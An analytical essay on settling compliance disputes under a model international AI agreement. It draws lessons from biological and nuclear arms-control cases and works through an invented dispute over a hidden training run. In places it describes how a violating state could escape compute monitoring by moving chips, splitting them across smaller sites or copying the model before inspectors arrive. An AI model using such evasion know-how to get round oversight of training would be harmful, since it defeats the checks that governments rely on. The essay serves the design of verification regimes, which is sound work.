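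The meeting heard the case in September, in eight closed sessions attended by 89 members and Syria, which has signed the convention but not ratified it. On the outcome, the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) says only that "No consensus was reached". Newspapers reported that 35 states backed the United States and seven backed Russia. A closer count in Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* found that 42 states, besides the United States and Ukraine, rejected the charges. Eight states thought Russia had raised questions that deserved answers, but none of them joined it in alleging a violation. Twelve took no side and 25 published nothing.

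Consensus was impossible from the start, because both the accuser and the accused had to agree. Arms Control Law suggests a qualified majority instead, but the result would depend on how the rule counted members that took no side. If every state that took a side had voted accordingly, the count, leaving out Syria, would have been 44 to 8 for rejecting the charges, or 85% of the votes cast. But 44 is just under half of the 89 members present, so a rule that counted all of them would have produced no decision.

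### The vote of 2 November 2022

On 24 October Russia made the first complaint under Article VI in the convention's 47 years. It attached a draft resolution for a commission of inquiry made up of all 15 Security Council members, with a report due by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The draft needed nine votes and got only two, from Russia and China, so it would have failed even if nobody had opposed it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

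Norway's delegate said the country abstained to protect "future good faith requests" (Heimerback 2022, *SC*). Norway also objected that the accuser had written the resolution on its own complaint. Mexico called the deadline of 28 days after the vote unrealistic. Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the charges lacked evidence, though Gabon had said six days earlier that there should be an investigation. The evidence had already failed to persuade the September meeting.

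UN disarmament officials told the Council repeatedly that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia replied, correctly, that the officials relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them. The officials themselves said they had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Their statements therefore showed that Russia had not proved its case, but could not rule out a Ukrainian programme.

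### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In March 1980 the United States said it suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would point to a forbidden weapons programme. Moscow denied any such leak for 12 years.

Outsiders had some reason to hesitate. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and *Biological Warfare* (Christopher, 1997) notes that governments have blamed natural diseases on enemy attacks for propaganda. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. No state called a formal consultative meeting or complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

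In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. American and Russian researchers then mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and animals had died farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

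Only one of the three accusations is known to be true. It never reached the formal procedures, and it took a change of government to confirm it. Three cases are too few for a general rule, but they are another reason not to treat silence as a sign of compliance. The pathologists' samples also suggest that an AI agreement should protect engineers who keep evidence of a violation.

### Dual-use sites

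The parties to the Ukrainian dispute agreed on many of the facts, including that the laboratories existed, held dangerous pathogens, and had received some of their funding from the Pentagon. The convention allows work with such pathogens for peaceful purposes, so the parties argued largely about what the work was for.

The model agreement avoids that argument because its rules apply whatever the purpose of a training run. A state that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP for an undeclared run could not defend itself by saying that the model was for medical research. A ban on training "for military purposes" would bring the argument back, because the parties could agree on how many chips and FLOP were used and still disagree about whether anyone had broken the rule.

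### Accusers in bad faith

An accuser may care more about sustaining the accusation than about the answer. In *Right of Reply*, an American statement, Ward (2022) alleges that on the first day of the September meeting, before the United States and Ukraine had given their presentations, Russia was circulating a draft text saying that they had failed to answer. Ward was speaking for one of the accused, but there is other evidence of bad faith. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to a laboratory that Russia had made accusations about for years, and Russia declined because such visits have no formal status under the convention.

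If a government would make the same charge whether or not the accused was guilty, the charge is no evidence of guilt (its likelihood ratio is 1), and others should judge only the evidence behind it. That evidence may be tainted. Russia collected much of its material in territory it had occupied, and according to Arms Control Law, samples from laboratories there would probably have little forensic value. An accuser in an AI dispute might similarly produce logs from a hacked or captured server. Hashes recorded before the dispute, as in Cankaya's design, would let a neutral panel check whether anyone had altered the logs.

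An agreement could also require the accuser to state at the start which records would satisfy it. If the accuser then turned down a visit that would provide them, it would lose the right to repeat the charge. Arms Control Law goes further and proposes barring an accuser from taking evidence to the Security Council after another formal body has found it insufficient. This would have stopped Russia's complaint, but it could also protect a real violator. The United States might have lost a vote over Sverdlovsk in 1980 and then had no new evidence to offer for years. A better rule would bar repeated evidence only if the accused had given inspectors access.

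### Is a detailed public answer worth having?

Think Global Health defends the 2022 meeting, arguing that American and Ukrainian efforts to be transparent protected the consultation process. The argument has some merit. The official page for the 1997 meeting has only a procedural report and a follow-up letter, while the 2022 meeting left more than 70 working papers, which other governments could study before the Security Council voted. Norway's delegation reviewed Russia's documents and found mostly assertions. A private exchange would not have let other states compare the charges with the answers.

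But the procedure did not force the United States and Ukraine to be so open. The sessions were closed, and each state chose which papers to publish. The Soviet account of Sverdlovsk was also detailed, but false. Detail helps mainly when outsiders can compare it with records the accused doesn't control. In an AI dispute, outsiders could usually check a chip inventory this way, but they might not be able to check an account of what the chips had been doing.

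When a meeting ends without a finding, each side can also describe the result as it likes. Ukraine later said the process had found no evidence of a weapons programme, according to UATV, although the official report contains no such finding. In December 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) was still calling its concerns "legitimate". An agreement could at least require the chair to publish, without either side's consent, a summary of which questions the accused had answered, which records supported the answers and what remained open.

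### Attempts to repair the convention

Soutar concluded in his 1997 letter that the members needed an effective protocol to the convention as soon as possible. They were already negotiating one that would have provided for visits and investigations, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group had still not finished in November 2026, and Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures should also cover threats to agriculture and risks from AI. On 7 December, while the group was meeting again in Geneva, the UN secretary-general urged it to step up controls (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). The convention still had no inspectors, more than 50 years after it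 took effect. The drafters of an AI agreement should be wary of leaving inspections to a later protocol, because any member that came to prefer the agreement without inspections could hold up the protocol.

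## A worked dispute from first signal to ruling

The dispute in this section and its probabilities are invented. State A and State B have both signed the model agreement, which forbids undeclared training runs above 10^26 FLOP. They use the procedural deadlines in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty. Daley tests ideas on a very similar case, a US-Chinese agreement under which each side declares large runs in advance, but does not follow a dispute from start to finish.

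A's satellites find a building in B that draws about 39 megawatts for no known reason. Trade records show that about 30,000 H100-equivalents went to buyers in B, but their current location is unknown. A laboratory in B also has a model that is better than the laboratory's known chips should have allowed. The building's power draw is consistent with the number of missing chips, since 39 megawatts is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, about what an H100 and its cooling need.

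At 40% of capacity, 30,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10^24 operations a day. They would pass 10^25 in about 10 days and 10^26 in about 97. A hidden run could therefore complete about 1% of the 10^26 threshold each day the dispute lasts.

### What A believes before it asks

A starts with odds of 1 to 50, or 2%, that the building hosts a hidden run. The table shows how each signal changes that estimate if the signals are independent.

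| Signal | Chance of seeing it if B is guilty | Chance if B is innocent | Likelihood ratio | A's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained load | 90% | 30% | 3 | 6% |
| Missing chips | 80% | 20% | 4 | 19% |
| Strong model | 60% | 30% | 2 | 32% |

The model has the lowest ratio because it can't be the finished product of a run that is still going. It might be an early copy from that run or come from an older hidden run, but better training methods could also explain it.

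The earlier decision rule set thresholds of 1% for a question, 20% for an inspection and 60% for sanctions, so 32% is enough for a question and an inspection but not for sanctions.

### The calendar

The day count begins when the chips start running, a date A does not know. The third column gives the draft treaty's time limit for each step. Where the treaty sets no limit, the timing is a guess.

| Day | Step | Time limit | Share of a 10^26 run done | A's estimate |
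|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A notices the load | None | 21% | 6% |
| 40 | A finishes its analysis and sends a clarification request | None | 41% | 32% |
| 42 | B acknowledges the request | 36 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 45 | B answers but withholds its records | 5 days from the request | 46% | 49% |
| 46 | A asks for a challenge inspection | None | 47% | 49% |
| 53 | The council approves it | None | 54% | 49% |
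| 54 | Inspectors enter | 24 hours | 55% | 49% |
| 61 | Inspectors finish | None | 63% | Depends on what they find |
| 68 | They report | None | 70% | |
| 82 | The council rules | None | 84% | |
| 97 | A hidden run would reach 10^26 FLOP | | 100% | |

On day 45 B says the building runs weather simulations, but it refuses to hand over meter readings or a chip inventory. Baker and colleagues describe a very similar answer as suspicious, in which an AI company claims to spend $1 billion of computing on the weather. At DeepSeek's rental price of $2 per chip-hour, B's chips would cost about $526 million a year, which is a lot for weather forecasts. A gives the refusal a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises its estimate to 49%.

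The council can cause most of the delay. Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, it may ask any state for more information before it decides, have the secretariat compile documents, or hold closed technical sessions. None of these steps has a time limit. One clause provides for a vote if the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, but its wording concerns rule changes, and the draft does not specify when the 24 hours begin.

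Council members may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A member that started at odds of 1 to 500 would put the probability of a hidden run at 9% after the three signals and the refusal, and would have good reason to vote against an inspection. A could try to persuade that member with secret intelligence, but would then have to reveal how it got the intelligence.

In that draft, an inspection needs eight of 15 votes. Scher and colleagues, from the same institute, propose a council that initially has only two members, the United States and China, and requires both to agree to an inspection. If B is one of them, it can block the inspection alone. Its veto would hardly change A's estimate, because a state that has already refused to share its records would probably refuse inspectors for the same reasons. To partly compensate, Scher and colleagues would have both countries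 run their own verification, with access to everything the agreement's technical staff collect. That would help A check B's declared sites, but the staff would have no data on an undeclared one.

Deadlines cover only six of the 82 days, five for the answer and one for access. The ruling comes 15 days before the run would finish, so three more weeks of analysis in A would delay the ruling until after the run had finished.

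Inspectors who arrive early, on day 54, face a different problem. The chips have done only about 5.5 × 10^25 operations, so B has not yet crossed the threshold and could say it meant to stop at 9 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to find the planned length in the run's settings. The agreement should therefore make it a violation to start a run of more than 10^26 FLOP without declaring it, as Daley's version would.

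### How the 97 days compare with real delays

In 1997 the CIA took 80 days to concede that the Kara Sea event was not nuclear. If A took that long after its first signal, it would reach a conclusion on day 100, three days after the run had finished. The United States accused China over Lop Nur five years and seven months after the event. In that time, B could complete 21 such runs one after another.

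The test ban's deadlines would be more dependable than the AI draft's, though not faster. If A requested an inspection under the test ban's deadlines on day 46, the council would have to vote by day 50 and inspectors would start work by day 55. They might not get into the building until day 78, which is still before day 97.

The run could also be faster than A assumes. It would take 78 days at 50% of capacity but only 39 at full capacity, so by day 45 even accurate meter readings could not prove that B had stayed below the threshold. A larger hidden project could finish much sooner. A discussion of the AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert Chinese project at the start of an imagined future deal, before allowing for detection. That many chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in two days.

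With a threshold of 10^25, B's run would finish ten days before A noticed the load. At the limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose, it would take about 23 hours, less than the 36 hours B has to acknowledge a question. Their draft avoids this problem by controlling the chips. States must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so moving 30,000 of them unannounced would already be a violation. The draft's chip register would be less useful on its own, because states need to update it only every 90 days, and by then B's run would be 92% complete.

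B could halt any hidden training run by switching its chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort at monitored sites, because the operator can cut the power to every chip from one point. If B idled its chips from day 45 until the ruling on day 82, it would lose about $53 million at the same rental price. Compensating B for that loss if it is innocent would be a better use of money than speeding up the council, since a shutdown protects A however long the diplomats take, provided that B agrees and A can confirm that the chips are off.

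### If one lawful data centre explains all three signals

A's 32% estimate assumed that, if B were innocent, the three signals would be independent of each other. But a single large cloud company might explain all three. It could have bought the chips through intermediaries to get around A's export controls, trained a good model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and installed the chips in the building to serve customers.

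Suppose there is a 20% chance that an innocent B hosts such a data centre, and that the centre is as likely to produce each signal as a hidden run is. The ratios for the separate signals can stay at 3, 4 and 2, but A can no longer multiply them. The probability that a guilty B shows all three signals is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43%. For an innocent B it is about 0.2 × 0.43, or 8.6%, instead of the 1.8% it would be if the signals were independent. The combined ratio falls from 24 to about 5, and A's estimate falls from 32% to 9%.

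At 9%, A should still ask a question but not demand an inspection. More signals of the same kind would not help, because the combined ratio can't exceed 5 as long as one innocent B in five would show them all. Even a refusal adds little evidence if the company fears its records would expose its suppliers.

A needs evidence that would distinguish a hidden run from a lawful data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for "secondary verification", costlier and more reliable checks that follow a first alarm, but leaves open what these checks should be. One option is to question the companies that equip data centres, since Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. A lawful centre becomes more likely if a known cloud company ordered the cooling units under its own name, and a hidden run becomes more likely if an unknown company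 ordered them for a food warehouse. A could question suppliers on its own territory between days 20 and 40, without alerting B.

### Would governments wait for the ruling?

Several organisations have run crisis exercises that resemble parts of this dispute, but none appears to have worked through one under the terms of an AI treaty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* comes closest to A's position. Players representing the CIA, the State Department, China and others faced a report that China had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. They had incomplete information and struggled to decide how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate.

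*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice in RAND's exercises depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's usual procedures. A's officials might divide in the same way. If some thought the model would be decisive, they would press for action before day 97, whatever the council was doing.

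Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Players don't risk a real war, so the game may exaggerate how readily governments would fight, but it does suggest that a slow procedure would lose support.

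The inspection stage has a better precedent. In October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in Snezhinsk, Russia, and simulated two inspections under the nuclear test ban. In both, the accused state blamed a mining blast, and the inspectors eventually located a nuclear test. In one game, the instruments registered 84 disturbances in two days, but only one appeared at two stations, because the hosts had added noise such as running machinery. Both games began when the inspectors reached the border, so they left out the council vote. The accused states were also both guilty, so the specialists didn't practise clearing an innocent one.

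An exercise for AI should begin with the first signal, and the organisers should decide secretly whether B is guilty. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a format that might suit it. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a two-turn crisis, although the crisis was about criminals misusing a model, not about a treaty.

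The AI Futures Project's plan, AI 2040, also includes an imagined dispute. Under the plan, the United States and China can each destroy the other's AI chips. When they disagree in 2031 about a Chinese company's new training method, the two presidents "bargain and threaten" by telephone until both sides accept a ban. A critical essay, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying chips. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning about AI would depend on experts who disagree. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation.

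The critic has the better argument for a dispute like this one. At 49%, A has good reason to inspect but not to destroy anything, so a threat of destruction doesn't give it a proportionate response. But the author has a point, because even in the more detailed MIRI draft, most of the schedule depends on the goodwill of the two governments.

### Ending one: a lawful data centre

In this version, B invites inspectors on day 45 instead of refusing, so A's estimate is still 32% when they arrive. The inspectors compare the building with its construction plans to check for hidden rooms, a method Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear inspections. The chips' identifiers match the missing shipments, and the work logs show the chips have been answering customers' questions. The owner turns out to be the cloud company described above.

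Suppose inspectors on a visit like this would find nothing wrong at 90% of innocent sites and 9% of guilty ones. Finding nothing wrong then has a likelihood ratio of 1/10, which lowers A's estimate from 32% to about 5%. If B had first refused to share its records and admitted inspectors only after the vote, the estimate would have fallen from 49% to 9%.

No ruling is needed, because A can withdraw its request or the council can record that B has answered. The agreement requires no remedy except any compensation due for idle chips. Under the decision rule, the remaining 5% would still justify a question, so the agreement needs to require new evidence before A asks about the building again.

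The company did break A's export rules, and A would like to know who its suppliers were. Under both versions of the draft treaty, inspectors must pass the council only what concerns the agreement. Scher and colleagues also require the technical staff to share inspection results with the United States and China without filtering them. If A is the United States, a company with no hidden training run would then have a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Letting the staff withhold evidence of unrelated offences would be safer.

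A learns that one lawful business can produce all three signals, so it should count them as nearly one next time. B learns that A can spot a 39-megawatt building and trace chips through intermediaries, which would help B if it ever wanted to cheat.

### Ending two: a violation, after the model has been copied

Here B refuses to provide its records, and its allies prolong the council's debate for nine weeks. The run ends on day 107 at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The council votes on day 109, and inspectors enter on day 110, after someone has carried a copy of the model out of the building.

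An engineer at the site kept the logs and takes them to the agreement's staff. The draft treaty protects such witnesses and their families, and requires states to offer them asylum. The inspectors find that the logs match the chips' identifiers and the utility's meter readings. If such a match is 1,000 times more likely after a real violation than after a forgery, A's estimate of the probability of a violation rises from 49% to 99.9%.

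Eight votes on the 15-member council are enough to find a violation. If B holds a seat in the two-member version, it can block the finding, and A can then only publish the evidence and act alone. The council can order B to surrender the 30,000 chips, worth about $930 million at H100 prices, and Daley suggests more intensive inspections or suspending B's access to the other side's markets. These measures make the next violation harder but don't retrieve the model, and Daley writes that detecting a run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

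B would need few chips to keep using the model. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues allow outside monitored sites have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, almost twice what a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up at 8-bit precision. Taking away B's chips would limit how many copies B could run at once.

B might also avoid most of the blame. The draft requires a state that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it, so on day 108 B could announce that it had just discovered a private company's run and stopped it. B would lose nothing by doing this because the run was already over. The council would then have to decide whether B had known about the run earlier, as in the Corfu case, and the 39-megawatt grid connection would be evidence that it had.

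A learns that its suspicion was right and that it lost the chance to stop the run by waiting for the council. If the council had been required to vote within 96 hours, as under the test ban, inspectors could have entered on day 51, when the run was about half complete. B learns that a violator can outlast a procedure that has no deadlines. Other governments see this too, which may harm the agreement more than B's model does.

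### Ending three: an empty building

In the last version, the inspectors enter on day 54 and find cooling equipment, cables and empty racks. By then B has had 14 days' warning since the clarification request. At the pace assumed earlier, 150 people could remove 30,000 chips in about 25 hours.

An empty building is suspicious but not conclusive. B says the chips did military work and that it moved them to keep a rival from learning about it. If 40% of guilty states and 5% of innocent ones would empty the building, the likelihood ratio is 8, and A's estimate of the probability that B is guilty rises from 49% to 88%. That is enough for sanctions but not for force, which requires 95%. A would also have nothing left to strike.

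The utility's records show that the building used about 40 gigawatt-hours in the 43 days before B moved the chips, slightly more than a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at full capacity. The records therefore don't rule out such a run, but they don't prove that one took place.

Under the draft treaty, the council could still rule against B for moving AI chips without giving 14 days' notice or letting anyone observe the transfer. The model agreement has no such rule, so the council would have to decide whether a forbidden run took place, with no chips, logs or model to examine, and would probably fail to agree. An order to surrender the chips would be of little use when nobody outside B knew where they were. The remaining options would be sanctions and a demand that B account for the chips somewhere else.

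If B was guilty, it kept a saved copy of the half-trained model and can continue. If it split the chips across six sites of 5,000 each, each site would draw about 6.5 megawatts, below the size that satellites reliably detect. Even if the split cut the chips' use to 30% of capacity, B would need only another 73 days to finish training after reinstalling them. A and B both learn that A should have watched the building before asking its question, and next time B may move the chips at the first sign of interest.

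### The dispute beside the test ban

The comparison with the test ban works best in the middle of the dispute, when the two states exchange questions and the council votes. It is weaker at the start, when A has to interpret its signals, and at the end, when B, if guilty, already has its model.

| Step | Test-ban counterpart | Match | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained load | Seismic event | Poor | An explosion has an exact time, but the load looks the same before and after the run passes 10^26 FLOP |
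| Missing chips and a strong model | Activity at a test site, radioactive gas | Partial | The gas can prove a nuclear explosion, but neither the chips nor the model proves a forbidden run |
| A's analysis | Location and the ratio of P to S waves | Poor | No known measurement from outside separates training from serving customers |
| Request and answer | Clarification within 48 hours | Good | The run continues while B prepares its answer |
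| Council vote | 30 of 51 votes within 96 hours, without the two parties | Partial | The AI draft has no deadline, and B may vote or even hold a veto |
| Access | Inspectors arrive within 6 days | Partial | They have one building to search instead of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but B can delete data in minutes |
| Inspection | Search for a cavity and gas | Poor | A cavity stays where it is, while B can move chips and copy a model |
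| Report | Within 25 days of approval | Partial | The AI draft has no deadline |
| Ruling | 34 of 51 votes | Partial | Eight of 15 votes, or agreement between the United States and China |
| Remedy | Loss of treaty rights, calls for sanctions | Partial | Another nuclear test might be detected, but B can use a copied model without being seen |

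## How unresolved allegations weaken an agreement

An unresolved allegation can damage an agreement long before anyone leaves it. The accuser cannot be sure that the other side is complying, so it hedges by funding a weapon or building spare computing capacity in case the agreement fails. This looks to the accused like preparation to break the agreement, and it may start to hedge too. Longstanding opponents of the agreement in both countries can then cite the allegation and the rival's preparations as reasons to leave.

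### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The inspectors at Votkinsk lived there under this treaty, but they left years before the dispute over the 9M729 cruise missile began.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that US officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008 and raised it with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014, the State Department publicly accused Russia of a violation, without naming the missile or citing evidence. The treaty's dispute body met in November 2016 and December 2017 and made no progress. Between those meetings, Russia apparently began to deploy the missile.

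The American evidence concerned two kinds of flight test. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018, Coats said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* that Russia had flown the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned. Coats gave no flight data that an outsider could check.

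Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017. It then said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test that September. That answer hardly helped, because a test flight from a mobile launcher would also have been short if the American account were true.

The United States had begun to hedge by then. In December 2017 it announced research on its own ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed research but not testing or production. Congress ordered a missile programme and authorised $58 million for defences and weapons to counter the Russian missile. American officials said they would stop the work if Russia returned to compliance. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the Pentagon still called the programme reversible in early 2019, when it announced that it would start making missile components.

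The Russian Ministry of Defence's *Russian Statement ~ Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) cites the $58 million, and the expansion of a missile factory in Arizona from June 2017, as proof that Washington had decided to leave the treaty before it accused Russia. This is wrong, because Washington made the accusation publicly three years before the factory work began. Russian officials may not have believed the argument, but the hedge gave them material for it.

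Members of Congress cited the violation when they demanded sanctions, new missiles and a halt to further nuclear reductions. A 2017 House bill would have ended the treaty's force in American law once the president confirmed the violation. That clause did not become law, but Congress said in a later act that it considered the United States entitled to suspend the treaty. A few senators tried to slow the withdrawal instead.

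President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. On 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the disputed 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly a forbidden distance, if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. On 23 January, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press, and said that the missile was longer than a permitted one only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. No American or NATO officials came. Moscow said it had earlier offered the information privately and received no answer, according to TASS's *US ignored Russia's offer to provide info on 9M729 at bilateral level* (2019).

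The Americans were right that a canister does not reveal a missile's range. But they also said that inspecting the missile would not settle the question and that only destroying it would be enough. Even if Russia was innocent, it would therefore have had no way to clear itself.

Both countries suspended the treaty on 2 February 2019, and it lapsed six months later. That day, Russia ordered work on ground-launched versions of its naval and air-launched cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *INF Treaty Suspension Opens the Door to New Missile Pursuits*. Better evidence of the 9M729's range came in 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reports that Ukrainian officials said Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that a source said one had flown 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war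 with Russia and has reason to stress the violation, but the report fits the American account.

The accusation was therefore probably true, but it was not the only reason the treaty ended. Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Defense Secretary James Mattis had said in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". The dispute probably made it easier to leave a treaty that some officials already found too restrictive.

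### Lop Nur and the argument over American tests

The accusation over Lop Nur fits the pattern less well because the United States hedged before making it. The country had observed a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests since 1992, but Trump ordered tests to resume about 14 weeks before DiNanno publicly accused China.

The order's words "on an equal basis" made American policy depend on what other countries were doing. If China had secretly tested, the United States could claim to be catching up. China called the charge a pretext and, as Liang reports, urged Washington to renew its commitment to the moratorium. Osugi considers the connection between the accusation and the return to testing still unclear, which is fair because American officials may have both believed the charge and found it useful.

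Osugi notes that right after Trump's order, Russia's defence minister proposed preparing for tests at Novaya Zemlya. Supporters of the test ban had hoped that American ratification would lead other states to ratify. Osugi fears that countries will instead test one after another, each citing the last test. A suspicious observer could see even the American chemical explosion of September 2026 as preparation for a nuclear test.

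### Agreements that outlived an allegation

Other agreements have survived years of accusations. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kilotonne limit on nuclear tests, but the Senate still approved the treaty containing that limit in 1990. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty outlasted six years of argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force after disputes over Sverdlovsk, Cuba and Ukraine. An article in War on the Rocks, drawing on a broad range of past agreements, concludes that people often misunderstand how violations affect agreements and that arms control is possible even in tense periods.

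In the test-limit and radar cases, both governments still wanted the limits, and the suspected violation would have brought little military gain. Better measurements reduced the doubt about test yields, and the Soviet Union changed its policy and removed the radar. The biological convention may have lasted for the less encouraging reason that it has no inspectors and places few burdens on its members, so they gain little by leaving.

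An agreement's survival is also a poor measure of its success. The INF Treaty lasted five years after the public accusation, but if the Americans were right, only one side was obeying it for much of that time. Coats thought this was Russia's aim.

### A simple model of strict and lenient rules

Governments have to decide how much suspicion should end an agreement. Let d be the chance that cheating ends it in a given year, and f the chance that a false alarm ends it although the state was honest. Let L be what that state loses if the agreement collapses, and g what it gains by cheating. A cheater can expect g − d × L, and an honest state −f × L. Honesty pays if

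(d − f) × L > g

If everyone is honest, the agreement lasts 1/f years on average. The table compares two invented rules, with L set at 100.

| Rule | d | f | Deters gains below | Average life | Chance of lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.10 | 80 | 10 years | 35% |
| Lenient | 0.4 | 0.01 | 39 | 100 years | 90% |

If cheating is worth 30, both rules deter it, and the lenient one is much better because it rarely ends the agreement by mistake. If it is worth 60, only the strict rule deters it. Under the lenient rule the state would cheat, and the agreement would last about two and a half years on average.

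The model does not include allegations that stay open, since each year the agreement either ends or continues as before. Lowering L can add hedging to the model, because a state that has prepared for the agreement's collapse loses less from it. If hedging halves L to 50, the lenient rule deters cheating only when the gain is below 19.5. A state that could gain 30 now prefers to cheat under the lenient rule, but the strict rule still deters it. An agreement with lenient rules therefore needs to limit hedging.

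The model also leaves out the accuser's motives. A government that wants to leave the agreement can raise f by treating weak evidence as proof. L also depends on f, because an agreement that will probably end soon by mistake is worth less to keep. If each of two honest states can set off a false alarm, the agreement's average lifetimes in the table fall by about half.

### Why closer monitoring can be hard to accept

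A state may have good reasons to refuse monitoring that would reduce doubt. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that could arm secretly and a rival that wants to check. The state must allow enough inspection for the risk of detection to deter cheating. But inspections also reveal weak points and other military secrets, and above some maximum of openness, the rival would gain more by exploiting these than by keeping the deal. If the minimum openness needed to deter cheating exceeds that maximum, no deal can work.

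When a state's satellites and spies can gather enough information to check the other side's compliance, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, a deal depends on how much inspectors would reveal besides the forbidden activity. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft. Their strongest example is Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but in 2002 American intelligence had little direct evidence and largely presumed that they continued.

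An open allegation can narrow the workable range from both ends. The accuser wants a higher chance of detection, while the accused, seeing the accuser hedge, has more reason to fear the information inspectors will take home. Coe and Vaynman do not model this effect. In their model, an honest state never sets off an alarm, so f is zero and a false allegation cannot arise.

Daley argues that AI could make the trade-off worse, because the same software that finds forbidden training runs can also extract secrets from the data. Repeated reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state must also consider what future systems could infer from stored data. It therefore shares less, which leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents cite this doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the inspected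 state worry more about espionage.

Suppose hourly electricity readings give a 50% chance of detecting a violation, which is enough to deter cheating. A new AI system raises that chance to 70%, but it also reveals when a laboratory starts training each new model, so the laboratory's government now agrees to share only monthly totals. The new system catches only 40% of violations from those totals, so the agreement no longer deters cheating even though the monitoring technology has improved.

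Slightly different numbers would reverse the conclusion. If the new system could catch 55% from monthly totals, the accused could share less and the accuser would still know more than before. Daley claims that better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement, but nobody has measured how often it would. That depends on whether engineers can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, which Daley calls filterability. Cankaya's network taps, which send out only hashes, are an attempt at this. Daley considers it still a conjecture that such methods would hold up against a state.

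### Does a short lead make AI agreements more fragile?

A few illegal missiles would not have won a war, but some governments may believe that a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive. If so, g is very large, and an accuser cannot risk waiting through a long dispute.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a complete pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each state, a successful secret advance 3.2, and getting caught in time 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Deterrence therefore does not require near-certain detection, though at 32% a state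 that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

The time to respond shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Catching up would take 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring therefore has to find violations faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months in the example it costs more than the pause is worth to either side. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two could not agree to a pause at the same monitoring cost, though they could at half that cost.

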